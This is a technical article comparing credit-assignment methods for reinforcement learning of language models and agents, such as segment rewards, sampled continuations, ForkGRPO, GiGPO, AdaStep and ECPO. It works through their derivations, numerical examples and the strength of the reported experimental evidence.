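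For agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns a reward for each step from preferences between whole trajectories. A version that learned token-level rewards did worse, which the paper attributes to noise.

### Noise, complete phrases or tuning

If segments help by reducing noise, performance should rise as the rewarded unit gets shorter, then fall when the rewards become too noisy. For Phi3-mini, results on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and raw AlpacaEval follow this pattern and peak at segments. Only length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't, because sentences score 1.5 points below whole responses, but that gap could be chance. The weaker results for sentences are therefore compatible with noise reduction if the best length is shorter than a sentence.

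Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, offer a formula for this trade-off. They give the total error over a response cut into K segments as

Σₖ Σₜ (rₜ − rₖ)² + c²K

where the inner sum runs over the tokens in segment k, rₜ is a token's true reward, rₖ is its segment's reward, and c² is the noise variance of a score. Fewer segments reduce the noise term but make each segment's tokens differ more from their shared reward.

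The noise term is correct if a segment's score is the average of independent token scores. But if the score comes from the segment's last token, which Li and colleagues also allow, cutting the text into fewer segments doesn't reduce the noise. Yin and colleagues read one score at the end of each segment, so averaging independent token errors cannot explain their gain.

Segment scores may also be less noisy because the scorer is more accurate at the end of a phrase, or because it is easier to train when each label leaves fewer scores undetermined. One label for a 250-token response leaves 249 scores undetermined if every token has its own, but about 24 if each segment has ten tokens. Li and colleagues report that token rewards often have 10 to 100 times the variance of sequence-level signals. That suggests noise, but some of the variance may reflect real differences between tokens.

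If the complete-phrase explanation is right, sentences should probably do best, since they express complete thoughts. The sentence rule on Phi3-mini was a poor test of this because it cut the text after commas and colons, where a phrase often depends on what follows. Proper sentence boundaries did better in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where the weakest of the three segmenters gave the worst results. Yin and colleagues also show a passage where their segment scorer gives low rewards to repeated sentences while a token scorer still rewards some of the repeated words. This fits the explanation but is only one passage.

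Tuning must explain part of the advantage of segment rewards on Phi3-mini, because changing the normalization or the split removes it on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The entropy threshold matters too. Yin and colleagues also tuned the baselines, but they don't report equivalent tests of normalization and splitting for sentence and token rewards. Still, tuning to one model is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since segment rewards also did best on the other two models with mostly the same settings. Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by running the experiments proposed earlier with the normalization and splitting rules fixed.

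## Segment values estimated by sampling continuations

When a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics or coding, the trainer can estimate each segment's contribution, which preferences between whole responses don't determine. The trainer stops a response at a segment boundary, has the model finish it M times from there, and takes the average reward of these continuations as the value of that point. A segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaced PPO's critic with these estimates, using boundaries at places such as line breaks.

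### Credit as a change in the chance of success

Suppose a response has three segments and ends in a wrong answer. The trainer samples ten continuations from the prompt and ten from the end of each of the first two segments. Six succeed from the prompt, seven from the end of the first segment and four from the end of the second, so the values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. The finished response earns 0. The three segments therefore get credits of +0.1, −0.3 and −0.4.

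Like true advantages, these credits add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, here −0.6, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (R − V₂) = R − V₀

Before its rescaling, GRPO would give roughly −0.6 to all three segments, including the first, which improved the model's chances.

The check applies only to complete answers, so no scorer has to judge unfinished text. But a segment's credit measures how much it helps this particular model reach a rewarded answer, not whether the segment is correct. A false statement that the model usually corrects later loses little credit, and one that never affects the final answer loses none.

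### How noisy the differences are

If the chance of success is 50%, the outcome of a single continuation has a variance of 0.25, and the average of eight has a variance of 0.031. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 0.0625, or a standard deviation of 0.25. A single measurement this noisy can't reliably detect a segment that changes the chance of success by 0.1. If the segment raises the chance from 50% to 60%, its measured credit is positive only 56% of the time, negative about a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise. Lowering the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each boundary.

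The estimates are still right on average, so the noise slows learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. The noise is also smaller when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. At a 95% chance of success, the standard deviation with eight continuations is 0.11. The last segment has only one noisy value, because its end value is the actual outcome.

With a fixed budget, fewer boundaries leave more continuations for each. They also produce longer segments, which tend to have larger effects. Since successive true credits are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome, which is 0.25 for a model with an even chance of success. If the segments contribute equally, a budget of 32 continuations gives these standard deviations:

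| Starting points, including the prompt | Continuations from each | True credit | Noise at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Doubling the number of segments therefore halves the ratio of true differences to noise. The noise column somewhat overstates the noise for late segments, where the outcome is often nearly settled. Longer segments improve the ratio, but they also make a good sentence more likely to share its credit with a bad one.

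Jia and colleagues tested how many continuations they needed on grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 32 continuations at each point and compared the sign of each credit with the sign from a random subset. The signs agreed 74.4% of the time with two continuations, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with sixteen. These rates are much higher than the 56% above, but the subsets came from the same 32 continuations they were compared with. The model also solved most of these problems, so many of the values were probably close to 1 and easy to estimate.

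Over the first ten training steps on these problems, between about 8% and 38% of segments in failed responses raised the measured chance of success, and between 1% and 5% of segments in successful responses lowered it. Some of these measurements are errors due to noise, but a reward for the whole response would give every one of these segments credit with the opposite sign from its measured effect.

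### Segment Policy Optimization

Segment Policy Optimization (Guo et al., NeurIPS 2025) has two versions, one for short solutions and one for long ones.

The chain version, for short solutions, samples nine continuations at each segment boundary. It ends a segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. Where every token is nearly certain, the model has little chance to go right or wrong, so measuring there would waste samples. In one example, the model calculated the price of 600 maple trees when the problem had only 24, and the "6" had a probability below 0.9.

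After training with this version, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which was 6 to 12 points higher than with PPO and GRPO. This version also beat VinePPO and spent less time on generation because it had fewer boundaries. With a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, it roughly equalled VinePPO, again with fewer boundaries.

Much of the lead over GRPO came from something other than segment values. The method applies each segment's credit only to the uncertain tokens and ignores the rest. Guo and colleagues also tested this masking separately:

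| GSM8K accuracy | Credit to all tokens | Credit only to uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Chain version | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment values add 9.3 points without masking, but only 3.1 points with it. The two techniques probably overlap because both concentrate the update on places where the model could plausibly have continued differently. Guo and colleagues suggest that masking also reduces overfitting, which they observed with GRPO when training accuracy kept rising while responses became less varied and accuracy on new problems levelled off.

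In a test of segment length, ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than after every five, and ending it after every hundred worked much worse. Each boundary had nine continuations regardless of the spacing, so shorter segments required more continuations in total. The test therefore shows that very long segments reduce accuracy, but not which length is best for a fixed amount of generation.

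The chain version discards its continuations after counting their rewards, which wastes a lot of computation when solutions are long. The tree version also trains on its continuations. It generates six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete responses. A branch's value is the average reward of the complete responses that include it, and its credit is its value minus the average value of the branches that split off at the same point. If every response ran to 2,048 tokens, sharing the earlier segments would reduce the total generated from about 440,000 tokens to 210,000.

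The tree measures early segments more precisely than late ones. An opening segment's value is the average outcome of 36 responses, a middle segment's is the average of six, and a final segment's is a single outcome. The 36 responses are less informative than 36 independent continuations, because groups of six share a middle segment. Guo and colleagues consider this allocation sensible because the outcome is less certain early on. Trees with four, six or eight branches at each split gave similar accuracy for the same training time, although the larger trees became more accurate than the smaller ones late in training.

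They compared the tree version with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which they trained with limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems under three limits at test time:

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | Tree version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

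The lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the limit rises, and 0.8 points is only four problems. The model mostly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens, not to solve harder problems. That is still useful, and one might expect it when training gives no credit to segments that make no progress. But the tree version used masking and the GRPO run did not, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from segment values.

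### Learned critics at a few boundaries

A learned critic can supply the values without extra continuations. However, it tends to make the same error on similar text, whereas the errors from sampling average out.

Gong and colleagues' method keeps PPO's critic but uses its predictions of later values only at segment boundaries. It still subtracts the critic's prediction at each token's own position, but that prediction is a baseline, so its errors don't bias the average update. Their bound on the bias was 1.83 for single tokens and 1.18 for 20-token segments. The baseline accounts for 1 in both cases, so the part that can bias the average update falls from 0.83 to 0.18.

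Gong and colleagues used sampling to check their estimates. They took random spans of text, sampled 32 continuations each from the start and the end of every span, and correlated the change in success rate with the advantages each method had assigned. Their method had the highest correlation, and standard PPO's was lower at every λ they tried. Across four thresholds for placing segment boundaries, higher correlations went with better final accuracy.

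Segments of equal length did not speed up learning in the preliminary experiments, even though the bound assumes equal lengths. Apparently the boundaries have to be in suitable places, and using the critic less often is not enough by itself.

Agents that use tools have obvious segment boundaries. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, divide each tool call into two segments. In the first, the model writes a search query or some code. In the second, it condenses the tool's output into notes, which then replace the output. The final answer is one more segment, so a run with two tool calls has five. Values should be easier for a critic to estimate at these boundaries than at ordinary tokens, because a run has at most 14 boundaries and the context changes a lot at each one.

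Suppose the critic predicts a 40% chance of success at the start, 70% after a search and 50% after careless notes. The search gets +0.3 and the notes get −0.2. If the final answer is correct, it gets +0.5, and the credits add up to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.4.

Training with this method produced more accurate answers than PPO or GRPO on three sets of questions that require searching. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 35.5% for PPO and 31.5% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 35.4%, compared with 24.8% for PPO and 25.8% for GRPO. Kumar and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the systems also differed in how the model used its tools and what stayed in its context.

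A test that kept the boundaries fixed and changed only λ gives clearer evidence. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% on five benchmarks with λ = 0, which credits each segment only with its own change in value, and 48.1% with λ = 0.1. The average fell to 40.9% with λ = 1, where a segment's credit is the final outcome minus the value at its start, so careless notes can't get negative credit if the answer is right.

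The trained 7-billion-parameter model also searched less often when it didn't need to. On questions that the original model had answered correctly without tools in at least one of five attempts, the trained model used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% after PPO. It also answered more of these questions correctly, 87.0% against 77.2%. When the critic already expects a correct answer, a search can add little value, so it gets almost no credit.

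All of this depends on an accurate critic. Kumar and colleagues first trained it on the original model's own runs, using a selected mix of questions that did and didn't require tools. Without this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's lead over PPO on one benchmark fell from 5.1 points to 1.7. Even with it, the critic lowered its prediction only 72% of the time when the notes omitted an answer that the tool had found, so the rest of these bad notes received no penalty. More training data of the same kind may not correct such errors. All the tokens in a segment also still receive the same credit.

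### The ForkGRPO theorem

In ForkGRPO, Jia and colleagues also estimate segment values by sampling, and they add an explicit shrinkage rule. They train a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked positions, although here it fills them from left to right. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses of 256 tokens, and the first becomes the reference. The trainer picks three branching points in the first half of the reference and samples eight continuations from each, for a total of 32 responses including the original eight.

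The average rewards at the prompt and the three branching points are used to compute a credit for each of the reference response's four segments. Training also uses the other responses, with each compared to those that began at the same point.

The theorem mentioned earlier compares the error of separate segment credits, before any shrinkage, with that of one shared number. Its proof is short. Let d₁ to d_K be the true credits of K segments and C any number that they all share. If d̄ is the average of the true credits, the average squared error of C is

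(1/K) Σ (C − dₖ)² = (1/K) Σ (dₖ − d̄)² + (C − d̄)²

Sampling more complete responses can reduce only the second term on the right, so the variance of the true credits always remains.

For separate estimates, let eₖ be the error in the value at the start of segment k, so the error in the segment's credit is eₖ₊₁ − eₖ. Each value's error has mean zero and variance at most ν²/M, where ν² is the largest variance the reward could have. The continuations at different points are independent, so these errors are uncorrelated and the variance of the credit's error is at most 2ν²/M. For the last segment, the limit is ν²/M. Separate estimates are therefore sure to be more accurate once M exceeds 2ν² divided by the average variance of the true credits.

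The proof still holds if the trainer chooses branching points where the model is uncertain, as long as the choice depends only on the reference and the continuations are fresh. The reference is one of the eight responses used to estimate the starting value, so for a given reference the estimate shifts an eighth of the way toward that reference's own outcome. This error averages out over many references.

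The theorem compares segment credits only with a single number shared across segments. It doesn't cover other methods that can also extract separate segment values from complete responses. It also doesn't establish whether segment credits make training more efficient, which depends on how noisy the updates are for a given amount of generation.

### Shrinking small changes toward zero

ForkGRPO multiplies each measured change in value, d, by

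d² / (d² + u)

where u is the limit on the noise variance from the theorem. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight continuations, u is 0.0625. (Jia and colleagues used rewards of −1 and 1 for mathematics, which doubles d and quadruples u, so the share kept is the same.)

| Measured change | Share kept | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.675 |

With eight continuations, the smallest possible change is 0.125, which is one more success out of eight. The rule never reverses the sign of a change. For the last segment, u is half as large, so the rule keeps two-thirds of a change of 0.25.

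The formula resembles the classical weight τ²/(τ² + σ²), but it replaces τ², the variance of the true values across segments, with the segment's own squared change, d². Large changes therefore shrink less than small ones, whereas a common weight would shrink all changes by the same proportion. But d² includes noise, so a segment with no true effect can keep a large credit if its continuations score well by chance. A classical estimator would use the other segments to detect that such large changes are usually noise, but this rule uses only the segment's own data.

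If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, shrinkage reduces the standard deviation of the credit for a segment with no true effect to 0.17, which cuts the squared error by about half. A true change of 0.1 gets an average credit of 0.067, so signal and noise shrink by about the same proportion and the change is no easier to detect. A true change of 0.5 gets 0.41 on average, and its squared error is about 18% higher than without shrinkage. The rule mainly gives segments with large effects more weight relative to those with small ones.

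Jia and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage can bias the credit of any segment with a real effect, and they don't claim that it always lowers the error. They also didn't compare training with and without the rule, so their results don't show whether it helps.

### How to spend 32 responses

A segment credit based on eight continuations is less noisy than a single outcome, but measuring the four segments of one reference takes 32 continuations. The trainer could instead sample 32 complete responses from the prompt and average their updates, which also reduces noise.

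Jia and colleagues tested this choice on GSM8K by dividing 32 responses among different numbers of starting points. Each figure is the average of five training runs, shown with the standard deviation between runs. The positions where the method is allowed to branch determine the token counts.

| Starting points | Responses from each | Accuracy | New tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 89.14% ± 0.38 | 8,192 |
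| 2 | 16 | 89.36% ± 0.19 | 7,184–7,680 |
| 4 | 8 | 90.31% ± 0.06 | 5,912–6,656 |
| 8 | 4 | 89.93% ± 0.11 | 3,740–4,608 |

Four starting points did best, which fits a trade-off between finer credit and noisier values. Four also used fewer new tokens than one, because continuations reuse the text before the branch. However, eight used about 30% fewer tokens than four, so the test doesn't show which of the two would do better if both generated the same number of tokens.

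Using eight starting points also placed some branches near the end of the response, where the continuations usually all succeed or all fail and so provide little to learn from. The drop from 90.31% to 89.93% could be due to these late branches instead of noisier values. Because the model trains on the continuations, adding starting points changes its training examples as well as the accuracy of the segment credits.

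A second experiment separates these effects better. With four starting points and the same sampling, training only on comparisons between continuations gave 89.69% accuracy. Adding segment credit for the reference raised this to 90.31%. This 0.6-point gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but it amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems.

These experiments all used one 8-billion-parameter diffusion model already trained with reinforcement learning, and each run added only ten updates. Longer training or responses much longer than 256 tokens could favour a different number of starting points. In the full training runs, ForkGRPO beat a version of GRPO for the same model by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four benchmarks. Each result came from a single run, and the 1.2-point gap was a difference of two problems on a set of 164 programming problems.

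## Setting the pooling weight from measured noise

Sampling fresh continuations at every turn of a long agent run takes a lot of compute. But an agent that attempts the same task several times often reaches the same state, such as a page of search results, so the rollouts a trainer already has can replace fresh continuations. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, estimate credit for single turns this way and add it to the credit for the whole run, using a fixed coefficient. Later methods vary the coefficient from turn to turn, and some set it from measured noise.

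### Comparing turns from the same state

The method, GiGPO, first gives each rollout its usual GRPO advantage, which we can call the trajectory advantage. It then looks for states that occur more than once, in different rollouts or in the same one, and collects the turns that start from each. A turn's return is the reward that comes after it, reduced by a discount factor for every turn of delay. Its local advantage is its return minus the mean return of all turns from the same state. GiGPO can also divide this by the standard deviation of those returns. The full advantage is

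A = A(trajectory) + ω · A(local)

where later experiments typically set ω to 1 and the discount factor to 0.95. Finding repeated states takes only a lookup table, so GiGPO needs no critic and no extra rollouts.

Feng and colleagues illustrate it with WebShop, a simulated online store. One rollout opens the second item on a results page, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another clicks "next page" and never finds the product. Suppose the reward for the successful rollout is 1, and its wrong click comes five turns before the end and its right click three turns before. The discounted returns are 0.77 for the wrong click, 0.86 for the right click and 0 for "next page". Before any division, the local advantages are +0.23, +0.31 and −0.54. This ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the rollout went on to buy the right item.

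GiGPO's success rate was more than 12 points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, and more than 9 points higher on WebShop.

The two advantages largely overlap because, ignoring discounting and the division by standard deviations, both start from the same outcome R. One subtracts the task's mean and the other subtracts the state's mean. With ω = 1, their sum is twice the difference between R and the average of the two means. Fixing ω therefore mostly amounts to choosing a baseline that pools the two means. Suppose the task mean is 0.5 and the state's true value is 0.8, which the trainer estimates from four pass-or-fail returns. The state's mean has a noise variance of 0.04, while the task mean has a squared error of 0.09, so the best weight on the state's mean is 0.09/0.13, or 0.69.

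As with any baseline, this choice affects the noise in the update but not its direction, as long as the state's mean doesn't depend on the action. This condition holds only roughly here, because a rollout can return to a state after a bad action and so change the mean. Turns from states that occur only once have a local advantage of zero, so their updates are about half as large as those of other turns.

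### The share of variance due to the action

An action's return reflects luck in all the later turns as well as the quality of the action. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which the task is to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in a three-meat flavour. Two rollouts reach the same product page and correctly click the flavour. One completes the purchase in 8 turns, while the other goes back to browse more pages and takes 23. The 15 extra turns of discounting remove more than half of the reward, so GiGPO gives the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the shorter rollout and −1.51 in the longer one.

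AdaStep replaces ω with a separate weight for each state, which changes these advantages to 1.07 and 0.35. Both runs succeeded at the same task, so they should share a trajectory advantage. The four figures then imply a trajectory advantage of about 0.67, local advantages of about 2.66 and −2.18, and an AdaStep weight of about 0.15 on the local advantages.

To derive the weight, let Q(a) be the expected return after action a, and let V be the average of Q over the actions the policy might take from this state. The true local advantage is Q(a) − V. The measured one is R − R̄, where R̄ is the mean of the N returns from the state. We want the w that minimizes the expected square of w(R − R̄) − (Q(a) − V). Setting the derivative to zero gives

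w = E[(R − R̄)(Q(a) − V)] / E[(R − R̄)²]

If the returns are independent, the top equals (N − 1)/N times the variance of Q across actions, because a turn's own return makes up 1/N of the mean. The bottom equals (N − 1)/N times the total variance of R, so the factor cancels. The total variance is the variance of Q plus the average variance of returns that follow the same action. The best weight is therefore

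w = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + average Var(R given a))

The weight w has the usual form τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance due to real differences between actions and σ² is the variance due to later luck. So w is the share of the variance in returns that the choice of action explains.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, w, the share of the variance explained by the action, is often small. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two actions, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. The success probability Q has a variance of 0.04 across the actions, and the outcome has an average variance of 0.20 after a given action. So w is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17, even though one action is twice as likely to succeed as the other.

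AdaStep estimates w by comparing the variance of returns within each action with the total variance. This requires at least two actions and at least two returns for each. The estimate is too high on average, because the actions' average returns differ by chance. If the choice of action has no effect on the return, k actions with n returns in total give an average estimated weight of (k − 1)/(n − 1) instead of zero. That is 0.14 for two actions and eight returns, and 0.33 for two actions and four returns.

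A more basic limitation is that the derivation covers only the local term. AdaStep adds the whole trajectory advantage to that term, and the trajectory advantage contains the same luck. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove, and in four runs it cleans the pot, which doesn't help. One of these runs succeeds anyway. GiGPO gives cleaning an advantage of 4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the other three. AdaStep changes these to 0.86 and −0.56, which moves the average from about +0.5 to −0.2. That is a clear improvement, but the useless action still gets substantial credit in the successful run.

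If we applied the same error criterion to the whole sum, the trajectory advantage would get zero weight in the simplified case with exact means. It differs from the local advantage only by the gap between the state's mean and the task's mean, which doesn't depend on the action. In practice, the trajectory advantage helps when few rollouts visit a state, but AdaStep's formula doesn't account for this.

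### AdaStep's results

Wang and colleagues compared AdaStep with GiGPO on ALFWorld, WebShop and eight simple tasks from ScienceWorld, where agents carry out virtual experiments. The table shows the gain in success rate in percentage points, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.60 | +0.66 | +9.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | +4.99 | +1.99 | +2.03 |
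| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.95 | +4.82 | +0.54 |

AdaStep does better in all nine comparisons, although the smallest differences are well within the variation between runs. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep also beat every fixed weight that Wang and colleagues tried on ALFWorld and WebShop, so the gains there aren't just due to a poor choice of ω for GiGPO.

They also tested whether the weights make the local advantages more accurate. For 3,666 WebShop states, they split the recorded returns for each action into two halves. They estimated the weights from one half and compared the weighted local advantages with each action's average return in the other half, relative to the state's average. Across 32 splits per state, AdaStep's mean squared error was 34% lower than GiGPO's. It was also lower than the error from using a fixed weight of 0.5 or dropping the local term.

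The second half is also a noisy estimate of the true values, but its noise adds about the same amount to every method's error. A greater concern is that both halves can contain turns from the same rollout, and the luck those turns share makes large weights look more accurate than they are. This would bias the comparison with GiGPO against AdaStep and the comparison with no local term in its favour. The test also doesn't measure the error of the full sum, which training uses.

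### When the weight cannot be estimated

Many states don't have enough returns for an estimate. One action may account for all the visits, or some action may have only one return. Wang and colleagues tried three default weights for such states on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Default weight | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| Mean of the estimated weights | 77.0% | 96.1% |
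| 1 | 82.4% | 97.6% |

This fits poorly with the shrinkage interpretation. If a state provides no evidence about its own weight, a hierarchical model would normally give it a typical weight from the other states. On WebShop, that was the worst choice and scored slightly below GiGPO's 77.6%. Chance probably explains part of this, since it would be odd for both extremes to beat a value between them. But keeping the whole local signal did best on both benchmarks.

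One possible reason is that these states are not exchangeable with the others. If a policy tries many different actions from a state, once each, the choice of action may be more open there and matter more. Another is that the local term has benefits the error criterion doesn't measure. It provides a baseline suited to the state, and its discounting rewards quick solutions, whereas the trajectory advantage gives the same credit for a success in 8 turns as for one in 23. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that minimizing the local term's error doesn't necessarily give the best weight for training.

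### Surprise as a proxy

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the earlier formula for mixing two estimates with overlapping errors to the trajectory and local advantages. If these errors vary with a score the trainer can observe, so does the best weight. An adaptive weight then has a lower error than the best fixed weight if it stays closer to this changing optimum, especially on turns where the two advantages differ greatly.

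A trainer can't calculate the errors without knowing the true advantages, so the paper's method, GACA, uses surprise instead. It divides the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response by the average for all turns in the rollout to get a ratio c. The weight on the local advantage is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, and the trajectory advantage gets the rest. A turn of average surprise gets a local weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets 1. The rationale is that the policy's probability is spread over several actions when it produces surprising responses, so the choice of action may matter more there.

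The experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, some of which came up earlier, compare this rule with fixed weights on ALFWorld:

| Weight on the local advantage | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (trajectory only) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (local only) | 84.60% |
| Set by surprise | 96.88% |
| Set by surprise, then shuffled within each rollout | 88.54% |

Mixing helps, as we would expect if the mixture is mainly a better baseline. The state's mean is noisy and the task's mean is imprecise, so a compromise beats both. Surprise-based weights add 3.83 points to the best fixed mixture. The shuffled control, which assigns the same weights to random turns of the rollout, scores 8.34 points lower than the original assignment.

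These comparisons are less certain than they look. Each figure comes from three evaluations of a single checkpoint, not from separate training runs. For the main run, the experimenters evaluated a checkpoint every five updates, over 300 updates, and chose the best one by the same scores they reported. Those scores are also noisy. At update 150, three evaluations of the same model gave 89.8%, 89.1% and 97.7%. Choosing the best checkpoint made little difference to the main result, since the last checkpoint scored 96.09%, but it may have raised the scores of less stable variants more.

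The shuffled control suggests how large the differences between runs might be. Its weights average about 0.75, and in a later sample four-fifths of GACA's weights lay between 0.62 and 0.90. Shuffling weights that vary so little adds noise equal to only about 1% of the mean squared difference between the two advantages. Yet the shuffled run scored 3.9 points below the run with a fixed weight of 0.75. It seems more likely that two runs can easily differ by about four points than that training is so sensitive to a little extra noise. Such variation between runs could account for the whole lead of surprise-based weights over the best fixed weight. It is less likely to explain the seven-point gap between the equal mixture and trajectory credit alone.

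Unequal training lengths can also distort comparisons with published results. GACA led the original GiGPO result of 86.7% by 5.5 points at update 150, when GiGPO's training had ended, and by about 10 points at update 275.

The evidence that surprise is a good proxy is also mixed. The experimenters sampled new responses at 32 pairs of turns, each pair from one rollout. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turn, compared with 10.4% at the less surprising one. But the theory requires the actions' expected returns to differ more at surprising turns. The measured variance of those returns was 0.171 at the more surprising turns and 0.250 at the others, with zero well inside the confidence interval for the difference.

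Surprise may also help because it depends on the response itself, so it can change the direction of the average update. Consider the undiscounted case with a task mean of 0.5 and a state from which the agent succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does. A response half as surprising as the rollout's average has a baseline of 0.75, and one twice as surprising has a baseline of 0.90. Their average advantages are +0.15 and 0, so training favours the predictable response even though it is no better. If the state's success rate is 10%, the averages are −0.15 and 0, and training favours the surprising response. GACA may therefore encourage agents to stick to familiar actions when they are likely to succeed and to explore when they are likely to fail. That could be useful, but it is not noise reduction. Shuffling would remove this effect as well, so the control can't separate the two effects.

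### Rarely tried actions

AdaStep scales down noisy returns but doesn't average them. The two identical clicks in the shopping example still get different advantages, although any difference between them must be noise. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, average the returns of all turns that take the same action from the same state, even if the model words the command differently. Their method, ECPO, then pulls each action's average toward the state's mean:

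(n × action's mean return + 2 × state's mean return) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of times the rollouts tried the action. An action tried once keeps a third of its distance from the state's mean, and one tried seven times keeps 78%.

In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 40%, the best weight on a single return is 0.17, which lowers the mean squared error by 17% compared with ignoring the local signal. Averaging four returns for each action raises the best weight to 0.44 and the reduction in error to 44%. ECPO's formula would give a weight of 0.67 for four returns, because its constant of 2 is correct only when the noise variance is twice the variance between actions, and here it is five times that variance.

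ECPO also reduces the influence of noisy states. It multiplies the local advantage by the share of return variance that lies between actions, which AdaStep also estimates, and by a factor that grows with the number of visits. If the rollouts include only one action from a state, ECPO gives the local advantage no weight, which is the opposite of AdaStep's default.

Li and colleagues designed AdaStep for cases like this one. Eight rollouts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of them succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds. GiGPO gives B a local advantage of 0.38 and A an average of −0.05, although a single success is weak evidence that B is better. AdaStep can't estimate a weight here because B has only one return, so it keeps the local advantages unchanged.

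ECPO's shrinkage reduces B's distance from the state's mean from 0.125 to 0.042. But ECPO then divides by the standard deviation of the shrunken action values, which is also small, so B's advantage becomes 1.34. Multiplying by the variance share, which is only 0.02, would almost eliminate this advantage, but the experiments set the share to at least 0.5 for states that occur late enough in a run and meet a few other conditions. In such a state, B's advantage is 0.67, which is more than under GiGPO. Li and colleagues argue that shrinkage cuts the credit for a lucky action to a third, but this assumes that the divisor stays the same.

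They report that this step lowers the standard deviation of the local advantages by 28% to 40% during training. This drop does not rule out more credit for lucky actions. In our example, the standard deviation across the eight turns falls by 41% even before the variance share is applied, because the seven turns with action A now all have the same advantage.

ECPO still improved success rates, averaged over three training runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points, respectively. On ALFWorld, the smaller model reached 89.8% with only averaging and shrinkage, and 89.6% with only the variance-based weight. No variant used averaging without shrinkage, so averaging alone may explain much of the gain from combining the two.

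Adding rollouts was less effective here than improving the weights. GiGPO reached 90.6% with ten rollouts per task, still below ECPO's result with eight. The evidence also became more uneven during training. States where some actions had several tries and others had as few as one rose from 9% to 28% of the total, as the policy chose the same actions more often and only occasionally tried others.

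### A large local weight early in training

The best weight may also change as training progresses. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different local signal, based on which runs turned out to succeed. An embedding model turns each state and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method gives higher scores to turns that resemble those in successful runs and requires similar turns to get similar scores. This is another form of pooling, because differently worded searches with the same purpose share evidence. It reduces noise but introduces bias when a small difference in wording matters, such as a wrong year in a search query.

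The full advantage is a weighted average of the trajectory advantage, with weight 1, and the local advantage, with weight ω, so ω = 0.5 gives the local signal a third of the total weight. When Jiang and colleagues varied ω on a 3-billion-parameter model, larger values made training more stable and raised the reward faster at first, but led to a slightly lower final reward. They suggest that the local signal helps most while successes are rare, and that its bias limits the policy later. Training on the local signal alone produced a final model only marginally worse than the standard one.

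A weight that starts high and then falls might combine fast early learning with a better final result, but each of these runs kept its weight constant. The result also may not apply to GiGPO, because its local advantages come from actual outcomes at the same state and so don't have this source of bias.

### Which rules are shrinkage estimators

AdaStep's weight on the local term is a shrinkage weight, apart from the upward bias in its estimate and the default of 1. AdaStep sets it from measured noise to minimize a stated error. But that error leaves out the trajectory advantage, so the sum AdaStep uses for training is not a shrinkage estimate.

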